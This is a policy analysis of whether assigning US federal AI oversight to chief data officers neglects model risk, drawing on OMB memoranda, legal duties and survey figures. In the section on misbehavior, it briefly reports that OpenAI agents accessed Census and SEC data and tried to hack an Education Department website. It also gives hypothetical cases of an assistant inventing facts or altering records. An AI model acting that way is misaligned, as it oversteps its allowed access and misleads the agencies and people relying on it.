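# Does Folding AI Oversight into Data Management Roles Weaken Attention to Model Risk?

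## Data governance, model risk and the officials responsible for them

Every US federal agency must have a chief data officer (CDO), who is responsible for the agency's data, and a chief AI officer (CAIO), who promotes the agency's use of artificial intelligence and oversees its risks. Congress created the data post in 2019. The AI post is newer and is based on presidential orders and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agency use of AI. The current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), known as M-25-21, allows an agency head to give the AI post to someone who already runs data, information systems or technology, if that person has "significant expertise in AI". Several agency heads have done so. *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing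 Many Hats* (2026), by the trade publication GovCIO Media & Research, found some overlap among the chief technology posts in at least 11 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies. Only some of those overlaps combine data and AI, as at the Agriculture Department, where Christopher Alvares is both chief data officer and chief AI officer.

Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research group on data policy, told GovCIO Media & Research that putting one official in charge of both data and AI removes a coordination problem and leaves decisions about AI to someone who understands the data it depends on. But an official whose training, staff and legal duties all concern data may pay less attention to failures in the model itself. An agency with complete, clean and lawfully collected data can still reject the wrong applicants because its model is out of date or because nobody tested the model for the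 task it is used for.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. The new term covers the same systems that the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence: machine-based systems that serve objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. Even a simple fraud-scoring system is therefore called "super intelligence" in a new agency memo, though its legal name is still artificial intelligence. This may change, because the president also gave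 his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The order also applies to job titles. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has become the Super Intelligence Office. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable applied the change to official titles there. Usage remains mixed. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that both terms appeared on the same departmental web pages. The term used here is “AI”, as in the statutes.

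### What the law asks of a chief data officer

Data governance means the rules and controls for the quality, ownership, access, privacy and origin of data. The provision that sets out the federal post, section 3520 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, dates in its present form from the OPEN Government Data Act of 2019. It requires a nonpolitical appointee with training and experience in data management, governance, collection, analysis, protection, use and dissemination. "Governance" there includes creating, applying and maintaining data standards. The officer has fourteen functions:

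1. take responsibility for managing data through its whole lifecycle;
2. coordinate with the officials who use, protect, publish and generate data, so that the agency's data needs are met;
3. manage the agency's data assets, including standard formats, sharing and publication;
4. consult the agency's statistical official on that work;
5. carry out a list of agency obligations found elsewhere in the same chapter of the Code;
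6. see that agency data follows best practice as far as practicable;
7. engage employees, contractors and the public in using public data;
8. help the performance improvement officer to identify and use data;
9. help the evaluation officer to obtain data;
10. review how the agency's infrastructure affects access to data, and work with the chief information officer to improve it;
11. see that the agency makes the most of its data, for evidence, cybersecurity and better operations;
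12. name points of contact for open data;
13. act as liaison to other agencies and OMB on statistical uses of existing data;
14. comply with related regulations and guidance, including any on certification and training.

The list does not mention models, algorithms or automated decisions, and no item requires the officer to test a system that runs on the data or monitor its performance. The eleventh function probably comes closest, but its aim is to increase the use of data. Each year the officer also reports to one committee in each house of Congress on the agency's compliance, including every requirement the agency could not carry out. That report would therefore cover a late data inventory but not an untested model.

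The law's silence about models has limited significance, because Congress wrote these duties four years before any president required agencies to appoint AI chiefs, and a person chosen for experience in analysis may know a good deal about models. For example, Taka Ariga, who was both chief data officer and chief AI officer at the Office of Personnel Management, had been chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

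The data work is still large. By 30 September 2026, agencies had to publish a full inventory of their data assets in a new metadata format, including entries for data they cannot release. The council of federal chief data officers issued a 78-page guide to help. In *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (FedScoop, 2026), the council's chair, Kirsten Dalboe, said many agencies would probably need longer: "There's always more data to catalog." She also said that AI readiness is nearly impossible for an agency that does not know what data it has. Cataloguing therefore supports an agency's use of AI, but when one official is responsible for both data and AI, it also takes time that could go to AI oversight.

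The 2019 legislation also created the evaluation officer mentioned in the ninth function, whom agency heads must choose for demonstrated expertise in evaluation methods. Evaluation officers judge programs and policies, so their work is only loosely similar to checking models. Still, Congress assigned supplying the data and judging the results to two officials with different qualifications.

### Drift, misuse and misbehavior

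Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The term comes from banking, and three US bank regulators revised their joint guidance on it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The regulators count only "adverse financial consequences" as model risk. That is too narrow for a public agency, because the harm may fall on a veteran or a benefits applicant and never appear in the agency's accounts, so the term here covers such harm as well.

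Suppose an agency trains a model on ten years of benefit claims, to pick out claims that deserve a second look for fraud.

*Drift* is a loss of model performance caused by a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The agency might redesign its claim form, so that the model receives answers unlike those it was trained on. Or fraudsters might change their methods, so that the old signs no longer indicate fraud. A data team that monitors incoming records has a fair chance of noticing the first change but could easily miss the second, since each record may look much as it always did. Someone has to compare the model's flags with what investigators later found to detect it.

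*Misuse* means using a model for a purpose or in a way that nobody tested or approved. Suppose a model flags insurance claims for a second look, and managers who are short of staff begin to reject flagged claims without one. The data and the model have not changed, but an error rate that was tolerable for choosing which files to reread now affects who gets paid. Bank regulators likewise say that an accurate, fundamentally sound model can carry high model risk when people misapply it.

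*Misbehavior* covers outputs or actions that a model's operators did not intend. For example, an AI assistant that summarizes claim files might invent a hospital visit, or an agent with permission to read records might alter one. Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

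OMB separates these risks from data risks. Its list of factors behind "risks from the use of AI" includes inaccurate or unreliable outputs, discrimination, repurposing a system for an unsuitable context, and deliberate manipulation by outsiders. The definition excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that go into a model. GAO made a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), its accountability framework for agencies, which has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The data principle concerns quality, reliability and representativeness, and the monitoring principle concerns whether a system stays reliable and relevant over time. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in INTOSAI Journal, a magazine for public auditors, lists detecting drift and moving a system from one application to another among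 the framework's topics. A data chief who simply extended existing work to AI would cover the data principle well and some of governance, but would need to add new work for performance and monitoring.

Data governance and model risk overlap, though. The bank regulators list the quality of inputs and constraints on data among the sources of a model's inherent risk, so good data governance removes some model risk before anyone builds the model. It plausibly removes a fair amount of the risk from drift that begins in the inputs, and very little of the risk from misuse.

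### Second posts, reporting lines and independent checks

A *dual-hatted* chief AI officer holds another senior post as well. The term describes the official's workload, but not whom the official reports to or whether the official checks systems that the same office builds or promotes. The reporting line, meaning the chain of superiors who set an official's goals, budget and appraisal, matters because people seldom object strongly to a project that their own superior wants finished.

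A chief data officer who also oversees AI has a conflict of interest when the data office builds models itself, or when the officer gets credit for how much AI the agency adopts. If program offices build the models and the data office only reviews them, the officer is not checking the data office's own work. Separating the data and AI roles would not remove all of the conflict, because OMB asks every chief AI officer both to promote AI and to oversee its risks.

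Bank regulators treat this kind of conflict as something to manage. They mention misaligned incentives between the groups that develop models and the groups that validate them, and they look for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. But they also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on organizational structure. If they are right, whether reviewers work in the data office or a separate one is weak evidence of how well they review models.

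### Four possible causes of neglect

If model risk gets too little attention in a combined office, there are at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest is **time**. An official with two posts has two sets of deadlines, and Ariga told GovCIO that additional titles did not come with additional hours. Hiring more staff or giving the official one fewer post would fix this.

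An official who has time to oversee AI may still lack the **expertise** to test a model. In testimony to the Senate, Ariga (2023) warned that agencies would struggle to manage AI responsibly without the necessary skills. A data chief who monitors models badly may be doing no worse than others in the field. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on workshops where practitioners repeatedly called for guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment.

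An official with enough time and skill could still treat AI as a branch of data management. This **focus on data** is the only one of the four causes that is specific to combining AI oversight with data management. A chief information officer who takes the AI post may well have a different blind spot, perhaps treating AI as a matter of security and infrastructure.

When the problem is a **lack of independence**, the official knows about the fault but does not act on it, either because the office has a stake in the system or the official has no authority to stop it. Ariga also testified that robust, independent audits are important to responsible AI.

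These causes should leave different traces.

| Cause | What neglect would look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Data duties slip along with AI duties, and AI chiefs with any second post show the same gaps | Model testing stays thin after the official gains deputies or gives up a post |
| Expertise | The office runs tests, and outside specialists find faults that the tests missed | The office has people who can test models and gives them other work |
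| Focus on data | Inventories and privacy reviews are thorough while nobody tracks model performance | AI chiefs with no data post neglect the same risks |
| Lack of independence | Reviewers report faults and the system goes ahead unchanged | The office halts or restricts systems that it had promoted |

Comparisons between agencies will be rough. Ariga notes that small and mid-sized organizations often combine posts because they cannot add another senior executive, so a small agency with weak oversight under one official might have had weak oversight under two. The most informative comparison would be of one agency before and after it joined or split the posts, provided its size and mission stayed roughly the same. Public records are also of limited help, because the AI strategies, compliance plans and inventories of AI uses that agencies publish mostly show that a process exists. An agency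 that publishes no test results may not have run the tests, or may have run them and not released the results.

The causes also reinforce one another. A data chief who is short of time will probably start with the most familiar work, which is data, and to an outsider this looks just like a focus on data. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see what the chief does when the workload falls.

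## What White House memoranda require of agency AI chiefs

OMB has written the rules for agency AI chiefs twice. Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, issued the first set in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10 that gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. In April 2025 the Executive Office of the President replaced it with M-25-21. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have revised M-25-21, though it has added a separate memorandum on language models.

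The two sets of rules have much in common despite the change of president. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found that OMB had kept the definition of AI, the post of AI chief, the public inventories of AI uses and the requirement that agencies stop using AI that fails certain minimum practices. Sorelle Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum while working at the White House and so has some stake in its legacy, but anyone can check the comparison against the two documents. The new text is about a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst concede that they often cannot tell whether OMB cut a passage to change policy or just to save words. Several of the cuts concern the distinction between overseeing AI and managing data.

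### Who may hold the post

Both memoranda let an agency head appoint a sitting data or technology chief who has significant expertise in AI. OMB has never defined that expertise. When it published a draft in 2023, some commenters asked for a list of qualifying education and technical experience. Others accepted combined roles only until agencies could set up AI offices under people whose main job was AI. OMB adopted neither suggestion. Its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), explains that the rules had to work for agencies that differ in size, mission, budget and expertise. That is a fair point about a small commission with few AI tools, but it is less persuasive for a cabinet department.

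M-24-10 contained one safeguard for large agencies (those covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act). It required "a primary role" of their AI chief to be AI "specifically, as opposed to data or IT issues in general". OMB had apparently foreseen that an official with a data or technology job might treat AI as just another part of that job. M-25-21 omits this language.

Agencies lost some protection, but it is hard to say how much. The old wording was "a primary role" rather than "the primary role", so an official could have had two primary roles, and OMB never specified how much time or staff the AI role should get. But an inspector general could at least have cited the sentence to a chief data officer who was neglecting AI.

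| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing officials | Eligible with significant AI expertise; at large agencies AI must be a primary role | Eligible with significant AI expertise |
| Rank at large agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | Same |
| Rank at other agencies | At least GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale | At least GS-14 |
| Access to leadership | High enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary | Same |
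| AI governance board (large agencies) | Deputy secretary chairs and AI chief is vice-chair; at least two meetings a year | Same chair and vice-chair; no minimum number of meetings |
| Program evaluators on the board | Always | When relevant |

OMB requires the AI chief to have regular contact with the deputy secretary, but not to report to the deputy. A chief data officer who takes on AI can therefore keep the same superior.

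Agencies may also use an existing committee as their AI board. In 2024 OMB cited as an example the data governance bodies that agencies had set up to carry out the 2019 data law. The merging of AI oversight into data management therefore began under Biden, and it involves more than the choice of one official. The 2025 changes to the board's membership move slightly further toward data management. Data officials, statisticians, lawyers and others must still have a seat, but program evaluators, who assess whether something works, now attend only when relevant. OMB also dropped its suggestion that agencies consider inviting the inspector general's office.

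### Data duties and model duties

M-25-21 gives the AI chief ten duties. Most involve advice, coordination or promotion, such as advising the agency head, representing the agency on councils, preparing the workforce, guiding investment and helping track spending.

The AI chief must ensure that the agency inventories, shares and releases its custom AI code and the data it used to develop and test AI, which is clearly data work. Maintaining the public inventory of AI uses, another of the chief's duties, requires much the same skills, although the inventory lists systems rather than data. OMB also encourages AI chiefs and data chiefs to work together on common data formats. A real advantage of combining the two posts is that one official can do all of this with one staff and one set of records.

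The model duties all sit under a single item, which has five parts:

1. establish a process for deciding which AI uses are high-impact, and for documenting the decision;
2. establish processes to measure, monitor and evaluate how well high-impact AI performs over time;
3. oversee compliance with the rules on AI risk;
4. establish a process for independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk;
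5. keep a central record of high-impact uses and of decisions about which uses qualify.

Three of the five duties require the AI chief to set up a process. They don't require the chief to run tests or read the results, so a data chief with little experience of models could technically meet them by issuing a sound procedure and leaving others to carry it out. Whether the agency finds faults in its models would then depend on those people.

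The duty to monitor performance has also narrowed, from the agency's AI applications in general under M-24-10 to only high-impact AI now. M-24-10 also required the AI chief to run a program for identifying AI risks and to conduct risk assessments where necessary. OMB told agencies to write a policy on generative AI with adequate safeguards by the end of 2025. But if an assistant that staff use to summarize internal reports invents a finding in one summary out of fifty, no specific duty requires the AI chief to learn the error rate.

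A data chief who becomes AI chief keeps all fourteen statutory data functions, because OMB leaves every official's existing legal responsibilities in place. But the details of the model duties come from a memorandum that OMB can rewrite at any time. An official who cannot do everything therefore has a defensible legal reason to do the data work first, even without preferring it.

In footnote 17 of M-25-21, OMB tells agencies not to assume that a model and its training data are equally risky for privacy and confidentiality. A fraud score with twenty numerical weights may reveal almost nothing about the claimants whose records went into it, however sensitive those records are. A language model that an agency has trained further on caseworkers' notes might repeat a claimant's diagnosis to someone who asks the right question, even if the agency removed the names. A data office that gives each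 model the sensitivity label of its training data would be too strict with the fraud score and could be too lax with the language model.

The footnote repeats one in M-24-10 word for word. The main text of M-24-10 also recommended a risk analysis specific to each model. The new text keeps the warning and a general instruction to assess the risk, but drops that recommendation.

### Minimum practices for high-impact AI

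AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. In 2024 OMB had separate categories for rights and safety, with extra requirements for rights, but it has since merged them. OMB presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, decisions on benefits, federal hiring and the detection of fraud against government services. The model that picks out suspicious benefit claims would therefore be presumed high-impact.

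The model could easily become exempt from the minimum practices again. OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a listed activity without being a principal basis for the decision, and a model that only chooses which claims get a second look is a good candidate. Once an official writes down the reasoning and notifies the AI chief, the minimum practices no longer apply. If managers later skip the second look and reject every flagged claim, the model becomes a principal basis for denying benefits, but the agency's records still describe it as a low-stakes sorting tool.

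The 2024 rules handled this situation better. Only the AI chief could remove a presumed use from the category, based on a documented risk assessment, and the AI chief had to reconsider the decision if the conditions or context of use changed significantly. Now "an appropriate agency official" decides. The AI chief may overrule that official at any time but is not required to review the decision when the use changes.

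These judgments can affect many people. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants, or checks quality before an offer, probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to belong in that category, so the advice presumably rests on the view that such tools assist a decision without being its principal basis. That view may be right when a recruiter reads every application, but it is doubtful when the recruiter reads only the twenty that the tool ranks highest.

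For uses that stay in the category, agencies must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
2. complete an impact assessment covering purpose and benefit, data quality and model capability, effects on privacy and civil rights, plans for reassessment, costs, an independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment;
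4. train the people who operate the system to interpret its output;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Ordinary data governance would supply part of one item, the account of data quality in the impact assessment, and might help with monitoring. Nearly all the other items concern the model or the people around it. Even when a vendor keeps its model secret, OMB expects the agency to query the system and examine the outputs, or to send the vendor test data and obtain the results.

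The monitoring requirement comes close to naming both drift and misuse. Agencies must look for changes in the system, its context of use and the associated data, but only "where feasible", and the accompanying human review need only be "periodic". M-24-10 required a review at least once a year and after any significant change, with new testing in real-world conditions and the involvement of someone who had neither built nor operated the system. An agency could review its fraud model every three years and still call the review periodic, even though fraudsters gradually change their methods.

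Friedler and Selbst point out two further deletions. Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let people opt out in favor of a human. Friedler and Selbst interpret these deletions as a retreat from individual rights. The deletions probably also make faults harder to find, because someone who does not know that a model helped reject a claim is unlikely to complain about the model.

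The original deadline for the minimum practices was 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 set a new deadline, giving agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following its version of the practices. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The exemptions cover intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, and pilots of "limited scale and duration" that the AI chief has certified. OMB does not specify how large or long a pilot may be.

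The AI chief can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, and may not delegate that power. Each waiver requires a written risk assessment showing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Nobody outside the agency has to approve a waiver in advance, but the AI chief must report it to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary to the extent that law and policy allow. Much of this procedure dates from 2024, when OMB added annual certification and public summaries in response to commenters' concerns about AI chiefs' discretion. OMB declined to abolish waivers or set time limits on them.

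Agencies can write broader powers into their own policies. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that lets its AI chief waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that experts were alarmed.

### Rules for the output of language models

In December 2025 OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, added a requirement that applies directly to the outputs of large language models that agencies buy. Its principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, come from President Trump's executive order of July 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies so that contracts for these models require compliance and staff can report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum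 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted memorandum*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of technology policy.

Data cataloging would not satisfy this rule, because a well-governed data office can still buy a model that makes things up. The reporting channel might catch some model errors, since an invented hospital visit in a claim summary is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. But it depends on a staff member noticing the error. It would not reveal drift in a fraud-scoring model, which is not a language model and whose individual scores may all look plausible.

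### Promoting AI while overseeing it

The White House presented M-25-21 as a change in the role of AI chiefs. Its *Fact Sheet* on the new policies says they will serve as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". When the White House (2025) announced the policies, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing. M-25-21 calls on the AI chief to "champion" the agency's AI goals.

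The same fact sheet also makes AI chiefs responsible for mitigating risk from higher-impact AI. On a generous reading, they should promote harmless uses and be careful with dangerous ones. That would be sensible if the stakes were always clear in advance. But as with the fraud model, someone first has to decide which group a system belongs in, and an official who wants wider adoption has a reason to prefer the group with fewer requirements.

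The conflict predates 2025. M-24-10 already required AI chiefs to advocate the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public, and some commenters on the draft complained that OMB was pushing agencies toward wholesale adoption. The later change was mostly one of balance. Seven of the 21 duties in M-24-10 came under a heading on managing risk, and that heading has disappeared. The fact sheet does not bind agencies, though, and the binding text still requires them to shut down high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices.

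Giving one official the jobs of both promoting AI and managing its risks has some advantages. Someone who wants AI to succeed has good reason to catch a failure before it becomes a scandal, and program managers may confide more in a colleague who helps them launch systems than in one who can only say no. But a launch brings credit within weeks, while harm from a drifting model may take years to surface, and the official may have moved on by then. The disclosure rules make this problem worse, because agencies must publish a strategy for expanding AI and a list of their current uses, but OMB does not require them to publish test results or impact assessments.

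Adding the data job may worsen the conflict a little, because the law requires data chiefs to ensure that the agency makes the most of its data, and AI is an obvious way to do that.

### A reviewer without a veto

The independent review is the main check on this process. Under M-25-21, the reviewer must work within the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system. The reviewer reads the impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. These comments go into the file and to the person who then signs to accept the risk.

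OMB wants that person to be at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. For the fraud model, this would probably be the manager of the benefits program, who is under pressure to clear a backlog and answer for fraud losses. The reviewer might be an analyst who reports to the same director. If the analyst writes that nobody has checked how often the model flags honest claimants, the manager must receive the comment but can sign anyway. By the "effective challenge" standard that bank regulators use, this reviewer has some independence but no guaranteed expertise and no power to force a change.

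The 2024 version was firmer, though not strict. It required the AI chief, an oversight board or an office with testing responsibilities to review the system and establish that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency also had to make the review part of an existing approval process, such as the security authorization that federal computer systems need before they operate. The reviewer now only comments, but under the 2024 version the reviewer reached a verdict that the agency had to incorporate into its decision to release the system.

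Friedler and Selbst defend leaving such decisions to agencies on practical grounds. Agencies reported more than 2,000 AI uses in 2024, far too many for OMB's one technical office to supervise, and clinicians are better judges of medical AI than budget officials are. Similar reasoning supports moving decisions down within an agency. A manager who has signed for a risk cannot later blame headquarters, and an auditor can see from the file exactly which warning the manager overrode. Friedler and Selbst also recognize the drawback that OMB ends up with requirements it can easily check, which are mainly procedural. OMB can confirm that a signed assessment exists much more easily than it can confirm that the reviewer understood the model.

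Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines who must approve a system. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest risk levels, the head of the department must approve those at the third, and the Treasury Board, which is roughly Canada's OMB, must approve those at the highest. Departments also publish the assessments. One weakness is that a department can lower its score by listing mitigation measures. Still, riskier systems need more senior approval, whereas OMB tells American agencies to delegate the decision as far down as is appropriate, even for high-impact AI.

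Delegating decisions helps a dual-hatted AI chief by leaving fewer systems to approve in person, so a shortage of time does less harm. The chief then influences decisions mainly through the procedure that everyone else follows. OMB leaves most of that procedure open, including what reviewers must know, which test results they must see and what happens when they object. An AI chief could require reviewers from outside the program's chain of command, or send unresolved objections to the board that the deputy secretary chairs. A chief who knows data best may well produce a review form that gives far more space to where the records came from than to how often the model is wrong.

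## How many agency AI chiefs hold a second post, and what it costs them

Of the 80 federal agency AI chiefs whom Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) had identified by 20 October 2024, 71 (89%) also held another executive or administrative job. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford University white paper, they looked for the AI chiefs of 266 agencies. They searched each agency's AI page, the government's AI.gov site and ordinary search engines, then read the compliance plans that agencies had to publish that September.

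The search covered large agencies well, finding a chief at all 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act and at 9 of the 11 other independent agencies with 1,000 or more employees. Many of the agencies with no publicly named chief are bureaus inside larger departments, and some may have given OMB a name without posting it. If small agencies combine posts more often, as Ariga suggests, the true share of chiefs with a second post could be a little above 89%.

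Most of the second posts did not involve running the data office. Wang and colleagues counted 23 chief information officers (29%), 12 chief data officers (15%) and 5 chief technology officers among the 80 AI chiefs. Some people appear in more than one group, such as the Federal Trade Commission official who held the information, data and AI posts. The three groups would total 40 people if none overlapped, so about 31 of the chiefs with a second post, and probably more, had a different main job. Some of them were presumably deputies, whom these counts exclude.

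The 89% figure is not evidence that second posts do harm. Only nine chiefs had no other post, too few for a useful comparison, and Wang and colleagues checked whether agencies met formal requirements, not how well they oversaw models. Their anonymous interviews with AI chiefs offer a little more evidence. Chiefs at larger agencies saw benefits in a full-time post, and one described the strain of answering Congress, oversight bodies and the press. A full-time chief would also face those inquiries, since they come with the AI job, but would have more time for them. Another chief thought a small agency might not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post.

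### Where the AI post sat in October 2026

GovCIO Media & Research's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster updated on 19 October 2026, covers 25 agencies and names someone in charge of AI at 18 of them. It includes all 15 cabinet departments:

| The AI chief's other chief post | Departments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Agriculture, Defense, State, Transportation | 4 |
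| Information | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Labor | 3 |
| Technology | Education | 1 |
| None listed, or unclear | Interior, Treasury, Veterans Affairs | 3 |
| No AI chief identified | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing, Justice | 4 |

Eight of the 15 departments therefore have an AI chief who also runs data, information or technology. That is fewer than the 11 in the outlet's broader summer review. Examples in that review included a Justice Department security chief who also directs the department's cybersecurity staff.

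Data chiefs narrowly outnumber information chiefs in the table, but two unresolved cases could reverse that. In July the information chiefs at Homeland Security and Housing were also the AI chiefs. Both have since left, and GovCIO Media & Research could not establish whether their successors took over the AI post. If both did, information chiefs would outnumber data chiefs five to four.

Outside the cabinet, NASA has one chief for data and AI, the Environmental Protection Agency's AI chief is also its technology chief, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still gives one person all three posts. Of the 18 agencies with a named AI lead, six combine the post with that of data chief, four with information chief and two with technology chief, counting the FTC twice.

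So the premise that federal AI oversight has been folded into data management holds for about a third of agencies. A weakness found in most agencies could hardly be due to the data post alone, since most AI chiefs do not hold it. It could still be due to holding a second post of any kind, or to the rules that every AI chief works under.

### What AI chiefs knew and what they had to spend

Wang and colleagues' review of the 80 officials' backgrounds suggests that agencies interpreted OMB's demand for AI expertise loosely. Forty percent had an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 43% had one in another field; there was no public information on the rest. Three had doctorates in computer science. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those seem to have worked mainly on AI. Most had long experience in information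 systems, cybersecurity or data governance.

Degrees are a crude measure of whether someone can oversee a model. An economist may know more about checking predictions against outcomes than a network engineer, and Wang and colleagues left out certificates and short courses. Perhaps more worrying, one AI chief they interviewed thought the council where the chiefs meet had too little real knowledge of AI, and several said people did not understand how AI differs from the traditional software agencies are used to.

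If that is right, AI chiefs of every kind often lacked expertise, so it would be unfair to single out data chiefs for it.

An AI chief without the expertise could hire people who have it. But the agencies that asked Congress for money to run the AI chief's office in fiscal year 2025 requested an average of $270,000, leaving aside the Defense Department. That might pay for one or two experienced specialists. Only 20 agencies asked for staff positions to support the chief, and outside Defense the requests ranged from one position to nine. (Defense asked for $435 million, for an office that had existed since 2022.)

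These figures make the situation look worse than it was because agencies prepared their 2025 requests largely before OMB issued M-24-10 in late March 2024, when many had not yet chosen an AI chief. Wang and colleagues also note that money for AI oversight may be in other budgets. A second post can help here, since a data chief can assign the data office's analysts to AI work, while a newly appointed AI chief with no other office may have no staff.

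Later job cuts probably removed some of the specialists agencies did hire. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, on the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting drive, found that about a quarter of AI-specific federal job listings dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired through those listings were still on probation, and so much easier to dismiss, when mass dismissals began in February 2025.

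### A survey that may rest on seven people

Another widely quoted figure is that 30% of federal data chiefs were also AI chiefs in 2025. It comes from the Data Foundation's *New Federal CDO Survey Reveals How Data Leaders are Navigating a Year* (2026), a press release about a survey that the foundation ran with the consulting firm Deloitte. The 15% that Wang and colleagues found is the share of AI chiefs who also ran data, not the share of data chiefs who also ran AI, so both figures could be accurate at the same time.

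The survey also had very few respondents. GovCIO Media & Research reported that it invited 189 people and that 12% responded, or about 23. The published percentages are consistent with that count: 7 of 23 would be the 30% who were also AI chiefs, 14 the 61% who rated themselves very or completely successful, and 22 the 96% who worked with AI leaders at least monthly. A few other figures fit a base of 21 or 22, presumably because some people skipped questions.

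The 30% is therefore probably seven of the 23 respondents. If the 23 were a random sample of a large group, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 16% to 51%. They were not, and data chiefs with AI duties may have been more willing to answer a survey about AI, or too busy to answer one. The invitation also went to statistical officials and others with similar duties, so some of the 23 may not have been chief data officers.

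News coverage has overstated the survey's size. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) reported 189 respondents, but that was the number of people invited. The 2023 edition was similarly small, with 27 officials, according to Government Executive's *AI is a rising priority for federal chief data officers* (2023).

The Data Foundation's press release gives the share of data chiefs with five or fewer staff as 48%, while Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* puts it at 57%. The foundation's own later summary, *Navigating Transition and Change* (Darris, 2026), also gives 57%, and Nextgov gives roughly the same figure. The gap looks large only because the survey had 23 respondents, so nine percentage points amount to two people.

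Despite those limits, the answers are some evidence about workload. About 40% of the respondents, or nine people, had lost six or more employees in 2025. A third had no contractors, up from 16% the year before. Some doubted that they could meet their legal duties.

The clearest decline was in work with people outside government. The share of data chiefs who dealt with the private sector at least monthly fell from 72% to 57%, and the share who engaged with the public fell from 40% to 28%. Nick Hart of the Data Foundation told GovCIO Media & Research that this was a warning sign that agencies were combining roles faster than they were funding them. He may be right, but the figures cover all respondents, not just the seven or so with two posts, and staff losses would explain the decline equally well. Among 23 people, a fall of 15 percentage points is also only three or four people, and different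 people may have answered each year.

The data chiefs kept up their work on AI. Seventy percent met AI leaders weekly, more often than they met any other senior colleague, and 64% were very or completely involved in setting data governance policy for AI. But they cut back on engaging the public, which the 2019 law requires of them. So a statutory duty does not always take priority when time is short, and political attention to AI seems to have mattered more here.

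That attention went to data for AI, though, and it is much less clear whether any went to the models. Neither the press release nor Darris gives a figure for testing models or monitoring them after deployment. Deloitte recommends clear data ownership, consistent definitions, good pipelines and traceable origins "so AI outputs are accurate, compliant, and trusted". These measures help, but readers might reasonably conclude that the data work is enough.

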